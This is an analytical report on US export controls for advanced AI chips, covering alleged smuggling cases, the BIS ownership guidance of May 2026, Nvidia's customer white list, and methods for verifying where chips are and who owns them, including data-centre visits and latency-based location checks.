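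In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian hardware company, and 600 of them contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China, and paid more than $20 million of the total in January 2024.

The hardware company was still reviewing the order when English asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to an email discussion about compliance. The company replied that Zheng's business was based in China and it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. In early February the chip manufacturer tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale was never completed.

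English tried again in April 2024, allegedly for a second Thai company, with an order for 500 servers and another signed certificate. That attempt also failed. In messages investigators later obtained, English wrote about faking company details, and Zheng told Kelly not to mention China. The three were charged in March 2026, and the charges are allegations.

The signed certificates did nothing to protect the seller, but checking who was actually in the conversation and trying to find the end user both worked. The first check depended on a careless mistake that a better-organised group would not have made, while the search for the end user did not.

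The Justice Department does not name the chip manufacturer, which was based in California and made processors for supercomputing. That description fits both Nvidia and its rival AMD. If the manufacturer was Nvidia, it could already verify end users in Southeast Asia, and stop a large sale when verification failed, more than two years before the white list was reported. The limits of its Megaspeed review would then seem to reflect its choice of which warning signs to pursue more than a lack of means.

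### What the cases have in common

The schemes differed in size and participants, but each relied on a buyer that looked plausible on paper and on false information about who would use the servers. In every case except the Thai one, the servers were allegedly shipped onward after the seller had delivered them or approved their export.

| Case | Declared buyer | Alleged deception | Where the servers went | Could a check before sale have caught it? |
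|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Unnamed company in Southeast Asia | False end-user records and data centre leases | China | Yes, if independent of the accused employees |
| Megaspeed and Shao | Shao's companies and a Japanese company | Orders hid Megaspeed and Chinese customers | China, allegedly; quantity unclear | Yes, if it covered the companies fronting for Megaspeed |
| Singapore | Companies in Singapore | Lies to suppliers about the end user | Malaysia, then unknown | Possibly |
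| Taiwan | Not clear from reports | Forged documents | China | Only if independent of the accused employees |
| Thailand | Two Thai companies | False certificates | Nowhere, as both sales failed | Yes, and it did |

The buyer is the easiest part of the method to check before a sale. Running servers as a business takes a building, a power supply and paying customers, and a company that intends to send the servers straight to China has little reason to arrange any of these. The paperwork is weaker evidence because the person lying about the destination usually supplies it.

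A check before the sale can show whether the buyer has a believable use for the servers, but not what happens to them after delivery. A neocloud with a real data centre and real customers could pass the check, install most of its order, and sell the rest to a broker. None of these cases clearly fits that description, but the targets investigators found were often careless, and a scheme run through a genuine business would be harder to detect.

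## Why did Washington press Nvidia to check who owns its customers?

A server maker can break US law by delivering servers to a data centre in Malaysia if the company running it belongs to a Chinese group, even if the data centre is operating and the server maker sees the servers installed. For about a year from May 2025, sellers could not be sure that the US government was still enforcing this rule. BIS told them on 31 May 2026 that it was, six weeks before the Financial Times reported on Nvidia's white list.

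### The guidance of 31 May 2026

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the November 2023 ownership requirement still applied. Under this requirement, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever the company itself is located.

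The law firm Crowell & Moring describes this requirement as "entity-based" rather than "destination-based", meaning that the need for a licence depends on who receives the chips, not where they are going.

The doubt arose because BIS had moved the requirement within the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exports of commercial goods and technology:

1. In November 2023 BIS put the requirement in section 744.23, as a control on particular end users.
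2. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved it to section 742.6 for the most powerful class of chips, and made it part of a new licence requirement for the whole world.
3. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

A seller could reasonably have concluded that BIS had dropped the ownership requirement along with the rest of the rule. In the press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said that its head, Jeffrey Kessler, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. It made no exception for Chinese-owned buyers outside China. A year later, BIS described the announcement as covering only the rule's "new compliance requirements".

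The move affected only the most powerful chips, which the regulations label ".a". The licence requirement for the weaker ".b" chips stayed in section 744.23, where it was not in doubt. So for a year, the requirement for sales to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia was clearer for weaker chips than for Nvidia's best.

BIS had also promised one regulation to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and another to replace it. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) report in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that no replacement had appeared by 5 June 2026. They add that on 12 May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the press release was a "rule" and so could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. The office can't force BIS to enforce anything, so the decision probably changed little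 in practice, but it added to the confusion.

### Did the requirement ever lapse?

According to BIS, Washington did not press Nvidia to check who owns its customers. A spokesperson said the guidance clarified requirements that had been "in place since 2023" (Quartz, 2026). However, in *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China*, Freifeld (2026) wrote for Reuters that the Commerce Department was closing a potential loophole "it had created" a year earlier.

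Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who worked on technology policy under Biden, went further than Reuters. In a post quoted in Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms* (2026), he argued that Chinese companies had very likely bought Blackwell chips at scale through their foreign subsidiaries. He considered these purchases legal because BIS had never updated its regulations to state clearly what it was enforcing.

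The best evidence for BIS's version is its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued on the same day as the 2025 press release. It told sellers to find out whether a customer's ultimate parent was in China, and to treat a failure to do so as a warning sign. It is hard to see why BIS would have asked for this if having a Chinese parent no longer mattered. But the guidance also advised sellers to warn customers that the chips needed a licence for certain destinations, and that warning did not mention Chinese-owned companies located elsewhere.

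McGuire saw evidence of the loophole in the 2026 guidance, in which BIS allowed, until further notice, "bona fide operators of data centers" to go on using and servicing chips they already had. McGuire took this as an admission that Chinese-owned companies had been buying the chips, but it might also have been a precaution taken without knowing whether they had. Officials worried that the gap had let Chinese firms buy Blackwell chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap.

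McGuire's claim that the sales were legal is probably too strong. The requirement remained in the regulations throughout, and a decision not to enforce a regulation doesn't repeal it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig makes a similar point in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, warning that confused companies may have broken the law by accident. Still, a seller that relied on the press release would have a decent argument against punishment. It is unknown whether BIS would have acted against such a seller before 31 May 2026.

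The number of chips that Chinese-owned companies bought this way is also unknown. One unnamed industry source told Reuters it was in the hundreds of thousands. Tom's Hardware suggests that the loophole could explain a 366% increase in shipments of AI chips to Malaysia, but companies without a Chinese parent were also buying chips for Malaysian data centres.

BIS may have acted when it did because of an unsigned paper circulating in Washington. The paper was dated the Friday before the guidance and warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened", according to Michael West Media's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (2026), which carries a later version of the Reuters story. McGuire said the guidance left a second gap, because BIS was still not enforcing a requirement for TSMC and other chipmakers to check that they weren't making advanced AI chips for Chinese front companies.

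Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it. A company official told Reuters that a Commerce Department letter had already clearly required Nvidia to get a licence before shipping the chips to such buyers. If so, Nvidia had less reason than other sellers to doubt that it needed one. Reuters did not report whether Dell, Supermicro and other server makers, which usually make the sale to the Chinese-owned company, had received similar letters.

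### A Malaysian buyer with a Chinese parent

Suppose a company in Johor, Malaysia, orders 200 servers with Blackwell chips. It has Malaysian directors and a real data centre, where the servers will stay. A holding company in Singapore owns all its shares, and a technology group headquartered in Shenzhen owns the holding company.

| What the seller had to ask | May 2025 to 30 May 2026, if the requirement had lapsed | May 2025 to 30 May 2026, according to BIS | From 31 May 2026 |
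|---|---|---|---|
| Where will the servers run? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Might the buyer send them on to China? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who owns the Johor company? | Advisable, but the answer did not decide whether it needed a licence | Yes | Yes |
| Who owns the Singapore company? | As above | Yes | Yes |
| Does this sale need a licence? | No | Yes | Yes |

If BIS is right, the guidance did not change the seller's duties. But the seller could no longer claim to have misunderstood them. A seller that traced the ownership only as far as Singapore would still get the wrong answer, because Singapore is not in Country Group D:5.

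The example is easy because each company owns all of the next. If the Shenzhen group owned 45% of the Johor company and several Malaysian investors owned the rest, the seller would have to decide whether the group counted as a parent, because the guidance gives no minimum percentage.

Suppose instead that the seller had delivered the servers in March 2026 without a licence. The Johor company could keep running them if it counted as a bona fide operator, but Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define that term. To buy more, it would need a licence, which BIS would refuse by default. The seller would have to decide whether to report itself. BIS mentioned its voluntary disclosure procedure, which Greenberg Traurig suggests may mean it expects companies to review their past sales.

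### What counts as knowing

A buyer can lie about its owners, so whether the seller broke the rules depends largely on what the law treats it as having known. The regulations forbid a company to go ahead with a transaction when it has "knowledge" that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability" that something is true. Investigators can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning others. BIS calls such avoidance "self-blinding".

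This standard is wider than the one in Huang's Senate testimony, which depended on what Nvidia believed. A seller might believe a customer is honest and still have ignored strong signs that it isn't.

BIS listed eleven such signs in its guidance of May 2025, in addition to its general ones. The most relevant to data centres and neoclouds are these:

- The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the controls began, or received many more afterwards.
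- The seller can't determine where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, or the customer won't say.
- The seller does not know where the servers will finally be installed.
- The data centre can't confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space to run them.
- A company that rents out computing power can't confirm that none of its users have their headquarters in China.

Some of these would have applied to Megaspeed, which began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese company. Nvidia first reviewed Megaspeed that year, before BIS published the list, but was still supplying it in 2025. The Supermicro defendants allegedly forged data centre leases, and so seem to have expected a question about space.

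A warning sign is a reason to investigate further, and many honest companies would show at least one. The first sign applies to almost every neocloud, because most are too young to have bought chips before October 2022. The last sign applies to companies that were lawfully renting chips to Chinese users. BIS was concerned that some of these users might train AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A company that supplied chips knowing this would happen might need a licence, even if the data centre had no Chinese owner.

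BIS also advised sellers to check when a customer was incorporated and who owns it, and to obtain a signed statement of who will use the chips and for what. Sellers were also to get written confirmation from the data centre that it can run the servers, and BIS recommended a visit by the supplier or an independent auditor to verify this. It advised extra scrutiny of data centres with more than 10 megawatts of capacity for such servers. Nvidia's reported visits and contract checks in 2026 resemble this advice from a year earlier.

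Lawyers at Hughes Hubbard interpreted BIS's May 2025 documents as groundwork for more cases based on "high probability". According to BIS's *Penalties*, the maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or $374,474, whichever is greater, and BIS adjusts the second figure for inflation each year.

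BIS recently imposed the maximum civil fine on Applied Materials, an American maker of chip manufacturing equipment, for shipments that reached China through South Korea. The fine was about $252.5 million, twice the value of the shipments, Mondaq reports. David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, called it the second largest penalty of its kind that BIS had ever imposed, but still argued that the legal limits were too low, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*.

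Losing its export privileges would be a greater danger to Nvidia than a fine. The maximum civil fine for $2 billion of illegal sales, which nobody has charged Nvidia with, would be $4 billion, or about 3.5% of its revenue in the three months to October 2026. If BIS denies a company its export privileges, the company can't take part in any transaction that the regulations cover, and other companies can't take part in such transactions with it. BIS can do this temporarily, for up to 180 days, without first hearing from the company. It seems unlikely to take this step against Nvidia, because so many American companies depend on its chips, but a smaller server maker or distributor might not survive it.

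### The suspended Affiliates Rule

A second ownership rule, the Affiliates Rule, could have covered some of the same buyers, but BIS suspended it after six weeks. Sellers generally need a licence to supply foreign organisations on the US Entity List. The rule extends the list's restrictions to any company in which one or more listed companies together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly (Federal Register (2025)).

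The rule took effect on 29 September 2025. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November. In exchange, China agreed to suspend new export controls on rare earths, metals used to make electronics and magnets, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025).

The rule was due to return on 10 November 2026, but days before, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. China announced that it would also extend the suspension of its export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) linked to trade talks between the two governments. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also treats the American extension as part of the trade truce.

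The suspension of the Affiliates Rule did not help the Johor company, which needed a licence for AI chips because its ultimate parent was Chinese, whether or not that parent was on the Entity List. The rule would make more difference to a Malaysian company owned 30% by one Chinese company on the Entity List, 25% by another, and the rest by Malaysian investors. The two Chinese stakes add up to 55%, so the rule would cover the company if it were in force. Without the rule, a seller might decide that it could supply the company without a licence, because neither Chinese owner has a majority and it is less clear that the company has a Chinese ultimate parent.

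The rule's history was a reason for Nvidia to make its checks stricter than BIS required at any given time. Squire Patton Boggs warned that BIS could reinstate the rule with little notice if the truce failed. A neocloud that could lawfully order servers in December might be ineligible by the time they were ready to ship.

### How strong is the evidence of pressure?

The Financial Times' sources said Nvidia tightened its checks after pressure from Washington. Tom's Hardware describes this as pressure on Nvidia to tighten its legal compliance. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Reuters names the officials or describes what they asked for.

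The Commerce Department had taken an interest in Nvidia's customers. Nvidia said the department had sent it a letter requiring licences. US authorities had twice requested its records on Megaspeed, and prosecutors had brought the Supermicro case in March 2026. Two weeks after BIS announced the Applied Materials settlement, Peters told companies to "follow the law or be prepared for the consequences". The warning was for exporters in general, but Nvidia had more reason than most to take it seriously because one of its customers was under federal investigation.

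The evidence about Congress is less direct. In autumn 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, and three other Republican chairmen asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate several companies as possible technology threats. Squire Patton Boggs cites their letter as a sign that Congress was watching the unlisted affiliates of Chinese technology firms, but it does not mention any request about Nvidia's customers. Members of Congress had also proposed bills on tracking the location of chips. Huang and Teter testified in December 2026, too late for their testimony to have caused a list that existed in July.

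### A favour to Washington, or protection from liability?

Nvidia may have made the white list to please the government, as The Next Web suggests. The company needed BIS licences to sell H200s to China, and it stood to lose if the government decided to require licences for Southeast Asian countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, as it did that November. A stricter list might have persuaded officials that a new rule was unnecessary.

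The other explanation is that Nvidia was protecting itself. If investigators later found its chips with a Chinese-owned company, a record of ownership checks and site visits would help show that Nvidia had not ignored a high probability of a violation. Removing doubtful customers would also make such cases less frequent.

The timing fits both explanations, but the Supermicro charges and the Megaspeed investigation are more likely than the May guidance to have been the main cause. The Next Web credits the guidance with turning "a shipping question into a corporate-ownership question", but the ownership requirement was already two and a half years old, and Nvidia said the guidance had changed nothing for it. The Financial Times reported in mid-July that Nvidia had been increasing its checks for several months, so it had probably begun before 31 May.

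Nvidia claimed it was already bound by the ownership requirement. If it had been checking ownership properly, few customers should have failed in 2026 for having a Chinese parent. Either its earlier checks had missed many Chinese-owned customers, and it had an urgent legal reason to repeat them, or it was now rejecting customers that the law allowed it to supply.

Some evidence suggests that Nvidia did go beyond the law. Before the government restricted remote access in November, Nvidia had reportedly told cloud companies to get at least 51% of their business from outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents this as an attempt to close off indirect Chinese access to its chips. The condition would be a poor defence against liability. If Nvidia knew that a neocloud was training models for Chinese military intelligence, it would not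 matter whether that client accounted for 5% or 60% of the neocloud's business. A limit on the total Chinese share makes more sense as a response to politicians who objected to Chinese companies renting so many American chips.

Legal risk therefore seems to be the better explanation for the ownership checks, and political pressure the better explanation for the limit on Chinese clients. The two are hard to separate completely, because the department reportedly pressing Nvidia could also penalise it. Better evidence would be why individual customers failed Nvidia's checks. If most had Chinese parents, Nvidia was mainly catching up with a 2023 rule. If most had no Chinese parent and were lawfully renting chips to Chinese clients, Nvidia was going further than the law yet required.

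## How does Nvidia check a customer, and what can the check miss?

The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Nvidia's staff visited customers' data centres, verified their contracts and interviewed end users. US law also requires a seller to find out who owns its customer. Reuters' summary in The Standard doesn't mention how Nvidia establishes ownership, and Nvidia has not published its procedure for any of the checks.

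Bruna Avellar, an independent researcher, and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared ten ways of verifying where AI chips are and who is using them. Their 2026 paper, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rates in-person inspections as highly effective, checks on a customer's identity and ownership as moderately effective, and checks of export documents as weak. The ratings are based on their own judgement, not on experiments.

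### Visiting the data centre

A visit before delivery can show whether the customer can run the servers it ordered. A server with eight Blackwell chips can draw roughly 14 kilowatts, so a neocloud that orders 1,000 such servers needs about 14 megawatts, plus more for cooling. A warehouse with an ordinary office's power supply could not run them.

After a delivery, the inspector can count the servers. This only works if the inspector knows what should be there, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend getting an inventory with serial numbers, a floor plan and delivery records in advance. Nvidia may have to get some of these from the server maker, which knows where each machine went.

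Counting every server takes a long time, so an inspector will often check a random sample. Suppose a customer should have 1,000 servers and 100 are missing. If the inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines, there is a 96% chance that at least one will be missing. If only 10 servers are missing, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector would have to check about 260 machines to raise it to 95%. A visit is therefore much more likely to expose a customer that has sent most of its servers to China than one that has sold a few.

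The inspector also has to check that the servers are real. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly showed inspectors replicas with relabelled serial numbers, and Avellar and Grunewald note that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. They advise inspectors to get the names of the customer's representatives beforehand, check the labels for tampering, and make sure the equipment works. A stronger test is to have a running chip prove its identity with a secret key built into it, since a key is much harder to copy than a label.

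Even a careful visit covers one place on one day. A customer with advance notice may be able to borrow equipment or bring it from another site, and servers present in March may be gone by June. The inspector may also not know about every site. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s, partly because they relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities. Afterwards the agency began to compare its inspections with other information about each country. Nvidia could similarly compare what its staff see with a customer's total purchases and imports. A comparison of this kind raised the doubts about Megaspeed's inventory.

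### Verifying the contracts

Nvidia has not disclosed which contracts it examines. The most useful would be the data centre's lease, its electricity supply agreement, and the customer's agreements with the companies that rent its chips. Together, they should show whether the customer needs the servers it is ordering. It would be a warning sign if a neocloud ordered 500 servers but had leased space for 100, or if its agreements to rent out chips began a year before its building would be ready.

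Nvidia can learn only whether the contracts are consistent with one another by reading them. To learn whether they are genuine, it has to contact the landlord or the power company, using contact details it found itself. Avellar and Grunewald rate export documents low because people can forge them.

Genuine contracts can also mislead, because a customer whose business is mostly lawful may still plan to sell some of its servers.

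Nvidia has one advantage over an individual server maker. A neocloud could order 300 servers from Dell and 300 from Supermicro, and show both companies the same lease for a hall that holds 300. Each company might miss the problem, but Nvidia could notice it if it collected the orders from both and added them up.

### Interviewing end users

An interview tests whether the neocloud's clients exist and have a use for the computing power they supposedly rent. The neocloud fails the check if a supposed client has never heard of it, or rents ten chips when the neocloud claimed a thousand. It might also fail if the client's business has no obvious need for so much computing. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biology laboratory with unusually high usage, which would be a reason to ask more questions.

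They consider this kind of comparison weak on its own, because a well-funded buyer can set up or acquire a company whose stated business explains its usage. An interviewer who relies on the neocloud to arrange the meeting may also be talking to someone it chose for the purpose. The neocloud's clients may also be entirely different a year after the interviews.

Usage records can fill some of the gaps. Suppose a neocloud owns 1,000 chips, which can provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its clients confirm that they paid for 600,000, the chips are probably in the data centre and busy. If the clients confirm only 150,000, either most of the chips are idle or some are somewhere else.

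Avellar and Grunewald propose a more detailed version, in which an auditor works out how much computing each client received:

*Total operations = peak operations per second × share of the peak actually used × seconds × number of chips*

This would help enforce a limit on computing for certain clients, though a client could exceed the limit overall by staying below it at each of several neoclouds, unless the neoclouds shared information. It would also help check Nvidia's reported condition that at least 51% of a cloud company's services go to clients outside China. That share could differ a lot depending on whether Nvidia measures revenue, chip-hours or operations, and the reports do not say which it uses.

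An interview may also reveal that a neocloud is lawfully renting chips to a Chinese client. Nvidia then has to decide whether to fail the neocloud for a legal rental.

### Tracing the owners

An ownership check is the most closely tied to the law, because the answer can decide whether the sale needs a licence.

The seller usually collects the customer's registration number, the names of its directors and major shareholders, and the percentage each shareholder owns, then does the same for every company above it in the ownership chain. It then compares the answers with official business registers and with US lists of restricted companies and people. Software can do much of this, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that it may miss a complex ownership structure if the records are old or incomplete.

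A customer fails if its chain of ownership leads to China and there is no licence. It should also fail if Nvidia cannot trace that chain to a parent company, because BIS treats an unknown parent as a warning sign.

Share registers show who holds a company's shares, but not always who controls it. A shareholder may be acting for someone else, or a lender may have more influence than any of the owners. The source of the money for the servers is therefore also worth checking. Prosecutors allege that Shuwei Shao financed purchases for Megaspeed and its customers, which a share register would not necessarily have shown.

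Ownership can also change after the sale, and Avellar and Grunewald see this check as a tool for screening before export, not for monitoring. The check doesn't help against a smuggler with no Chinese owner either.

All four checks depend on the people who carry them out. Nvidia loses a sale when a customer fails a check, and in both the Supermicro and Taiwanese cases the accused include people who worked for the seller. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit independent auditors to review whether sellers check their customers properly. No such system existed when they wrote in mid-2026.

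### Were the removed customers smugglers?

More than half of Nvidia's previous customers reportedly failed its first review. Failing doesn't prove that a customer was smuggling chips.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nvidia had 100 customers, that 10 of them were diverting chips, and that it removed 51. Even if the checks caught all 10, the other 41 companies removed, about 80% of the 51, were not diverting chips. Diverters could make up most of the 51 only if at least 26 of the original 100 customers were diverting chips.

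The checks could still have been worthwhile. That depends on who was left:

| Invented example: 100 customers, 10 diverting, 51 removed | Diverters removed | Others removed | Diverters among the 49 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks catch every diverter | 10 | 41 | 0 (0%) |
| Checks catch most diverters | 9 | 42 | 1 (2%) |
| Checks catch few diverters | 4 | 47 | 6 (12%) |

Before the review, 10% of the customers were diverting chips. If the checks catch most of them, that share falls to 2% among the companies still approved, even though the great majority of the removed companies were not diverting chips. If the checks catch few, the share rises to 12%, and the remaining diverters now have Nvidia's approval.

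The checks could reject honest customers and approve smugglers if they mainly measured how well a company kept its records. A new neocloud with honest owners might have disorganised paperwork, while a smuggling group that expected an inspection would have prepared for one. Checks that are hard to prepare for, such as unannounced visits, are less likely to lead to these errors.

The size of the cut therefore says little about how well it worked.

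### How the US government checks buyers

BIS makes its own visits, called end-use checks, to see whether exported goods are where they should be and the buyer is using them as declared. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment, and the other 1,786 came afterwards, when officers could discover a diversion but no longer prevent it.

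These figures cover everything from machine tools to aircraft parts, and BIS does not give a separate number for AI chips. The checks before shipment are linked to licence applications, so they would have been of little use for most sales to Malaysian neoclouds before November 2026, which involved no application.

BIS has few people to do this work. In her proposed *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, Kamlager-Dove (2026), a Democratic congresswoman from California, says BIS had 11 export control officers abroad as of 2025 and dozens of countries had no officer assigned to them. BIS says its officers abroad carried out about 88% of the year's checks. If there were 11 of them, each averaged almost 150 checks, or about three every working week, while also dealing with foreign governments and companies.

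In July 2026 the head of BIS, Kessler (2026), gave a higher figure in *FY27 BIS Budget*, telling a House committee that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. He may have been counting other staff too, or BIS may have hired more. He also asked for money to increase the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669, and said its officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle". David Peters (2026), who runs the unit, had told Congress in February, in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, that violators took advantage of its small staff by diverting more goods through more complicated networks.

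BIS requested $450 million to fund all of its work in the 2027 financial year, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. At the rate of its most recent quarter, Nvidia takes in that much revenue in less than nine hours. Nvidia could easily afford more inspectors than the government has, and it can stop supplying a customer without proving anything in court. But it can't seize documents or arrest anyone, and a customer can refuse to let Nvidia's staff in.

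Government inspectors make mistakes too. The alleged replicas in the Supermicro case were on display when the Commerce Department's officer visited. Kamlager-Dove's proposal describes the opposite error, in which BIS wrongly puts a company on a watch list after a failed or inconclusive check.

### Approval in advance

The US government's closest equivalent to a white list is the validated end-user programme. BIS investigates a buyer once, and if it approves, sellers can supply that buyer without applying for a licence each time. A BIS rule of 30 September 2024 extended the programme to data centres. Data centres in China and other Country Group D:5 countries can't join, as the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024) explains.

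A committee with members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides on each application. BIS says the committee considers the technology involved, the data centre's own customers and its plans for complying with the rules, among other factors. The conditions go further than anything in the reports about Nvidia:

- The operator has to allow inspections, protect the site against intruders and hackers, and report to BIS. The government of the host country may also have to give assurances (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg list these requirements).
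- It must keep an inventory of its chips and report twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald.
- BIS can forbid it to provide more than a certain amount of computing power to countries or organisations of concern.
- Before the first shipment, it has to certify what it will use the chips for. Export Compliance Daily (2024) describes this condition and the limit on computing power.
- It may move the chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites, and needs separate permission to send them abroad, under the text of the rule published by BIS.

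| | Nvidia's white list, as reported | Validated end-user programme for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Nvidia, with "oversight" from the Commerce Department | Four government departments |
| Are the criteria public? | No | Yes |
| Are the approved names public? | No | Yes, with their locations |
| What does approval cover? | A customer | A customer's specified data centres |
| What does the customer gain? | It can buy Nvidia's AI chips, but a sale may still need a licence | Sellers can supply it without individual licences |

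A rejected applicant can at least read the government's criteria. They include respect for human rights and a record of meeting security standards and complying with US export law, or a credible plan to do so. But these criteria are not entirely clear. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, a copy of the regulations from August 2026, still sets out the criteria for "national" and "universal" validated end users, which are categories from the AI Diffusion Rule that BIS had stopped enforcing more than a year earlier.

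The government can also withdraw its approval. At the end of 2025, BIS removed three Chinese facilities from the general programme, according to the law firm Miller Chevalier. Suppliers could learn of the removals from a public notice, but they could not find out about Nvidia's internal block on Megaspeed.

Most Malaysian neoclouds had little reason to apply to the government's programme while sellers could supply them without a licence. Nvidia's list covered buyers that the programme was not designed to attract.

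BIS has other ways to approve buyers by name. In July 2026 it added G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and the related company Core42 to a list of approved recipients under a separate licence exception. The regulations, as copied by CustomsMobile, let them receive chips at any of their addresses in the country, a looser rule than approving one data centre at a time.

### Finding a chip after the sale

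None of Nvidia's reported checks can follow a chip continuously. Location verification is meant to do this by timing how long a chip takes to answer a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* presents it as a response to BIS's staff shortage, because a computer could check thousands of chips without anyone visiting them.

It works like this:

1. A computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number over the internet.
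2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered, and measures how long the reply took.
4. The server works out the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to travel both ways, so the greatest distance is:

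*Distance = 200 km per millisecond × reply time ÷ 2*

If the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip is within about 200 km. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the chip could be no more than 300 km away, because the signal has to travel there and back.

A landmark server in Singapore could help check that a chip is in neighboring Johor and not in China. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least about 20 milliseconds. A reply in 2 milliseconds would rule out China. The method would be less decisive for a chip in Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, and would need an even faster reply or more landmark servers.

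A slow reply proves much less. A chip that takes 25 milliseconds to answer might be in southern China, or in Johor with a bad connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that the delay depends on how directly the message travels and how busy the network is. Combining measurements from several landmark servers gives a better estimate of the chip's location, and information about the network can provide further evidence.

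#### Why the chip needs a key

The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that a smuggler can't leave an ordinary computer in Johor to answer in its place. Without the key, that computer has to pass the message to the real chip and wait for the signature, which takes longer. The method therefore works only if nobody can copy the key out of the chip.

Users of some rented cloud chips do not have access to this kind of identity check. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a substitute that identifies each chip by small differences in timing between its parts and combines this fingerprint with measurements of network delay. In a test with 167 landmarks, the method placed an older Nvidia chip, the V100, within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. It located a B200 to within 44 km. Either result would be precise enough to tell Johor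 from China, but the paper describes the guarantees as weaker than those of a built-in key.

#### What it would miss

The method works only if the chip is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it can't detect a diversion during shipping or storage, before the servers reach a data centre. If a smuggled chip never contacts a landmark server, the method can't show that the chip is in China, although the lack of contact would be a reason to send an inspector. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that someone could interfere with the network or take over a landmark server, and they suggest a dense network of servers near high-risk countries as a partial remedy.

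Chips can also stop responding because they break, are kept as spares, or lose their network connection. Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that tracking would produce many "false positives", each of which BIS would have to investigate. Dunlap considered better paperwork and more end-use checks more realistic. The objection is serious because BIS already has more leads than it can handle, but BIS could reduce the problem by investigating only when many of one customer's chips stopped responding at the same time.

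Experts also disagree about how soon the technology could be ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years and calls the method relatively imprecise. Avellar and Grunewald list it among measures that could be in place in about a year, and note that a basic version has already worked on Nvidia's H100. They cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip's software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers, which are small amounts for Nvidia.

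Another proposed method is cruder but needs no new software. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners a day or two to send those chips to a nearby US embassy. An owner whose chips were in China would struggle to get them back in time. The burden would be modest, since data centres already replace faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre replaces about 0.45% of its chips each year. But the embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

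No form of location verification would detect remote access. If a company in Shenzhen rents a chip in Johor, the chip is still where it should be. Location verification also can't show who owns the data centre, so it would add to Nvidia's other checks without replacing them.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Nvidia announced a similar tool, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could show which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not discuss whether the tool could prevent smuggling (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review). Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia's method measures communication delays with its own servers, and that Blackwell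 chips were due to get it first.

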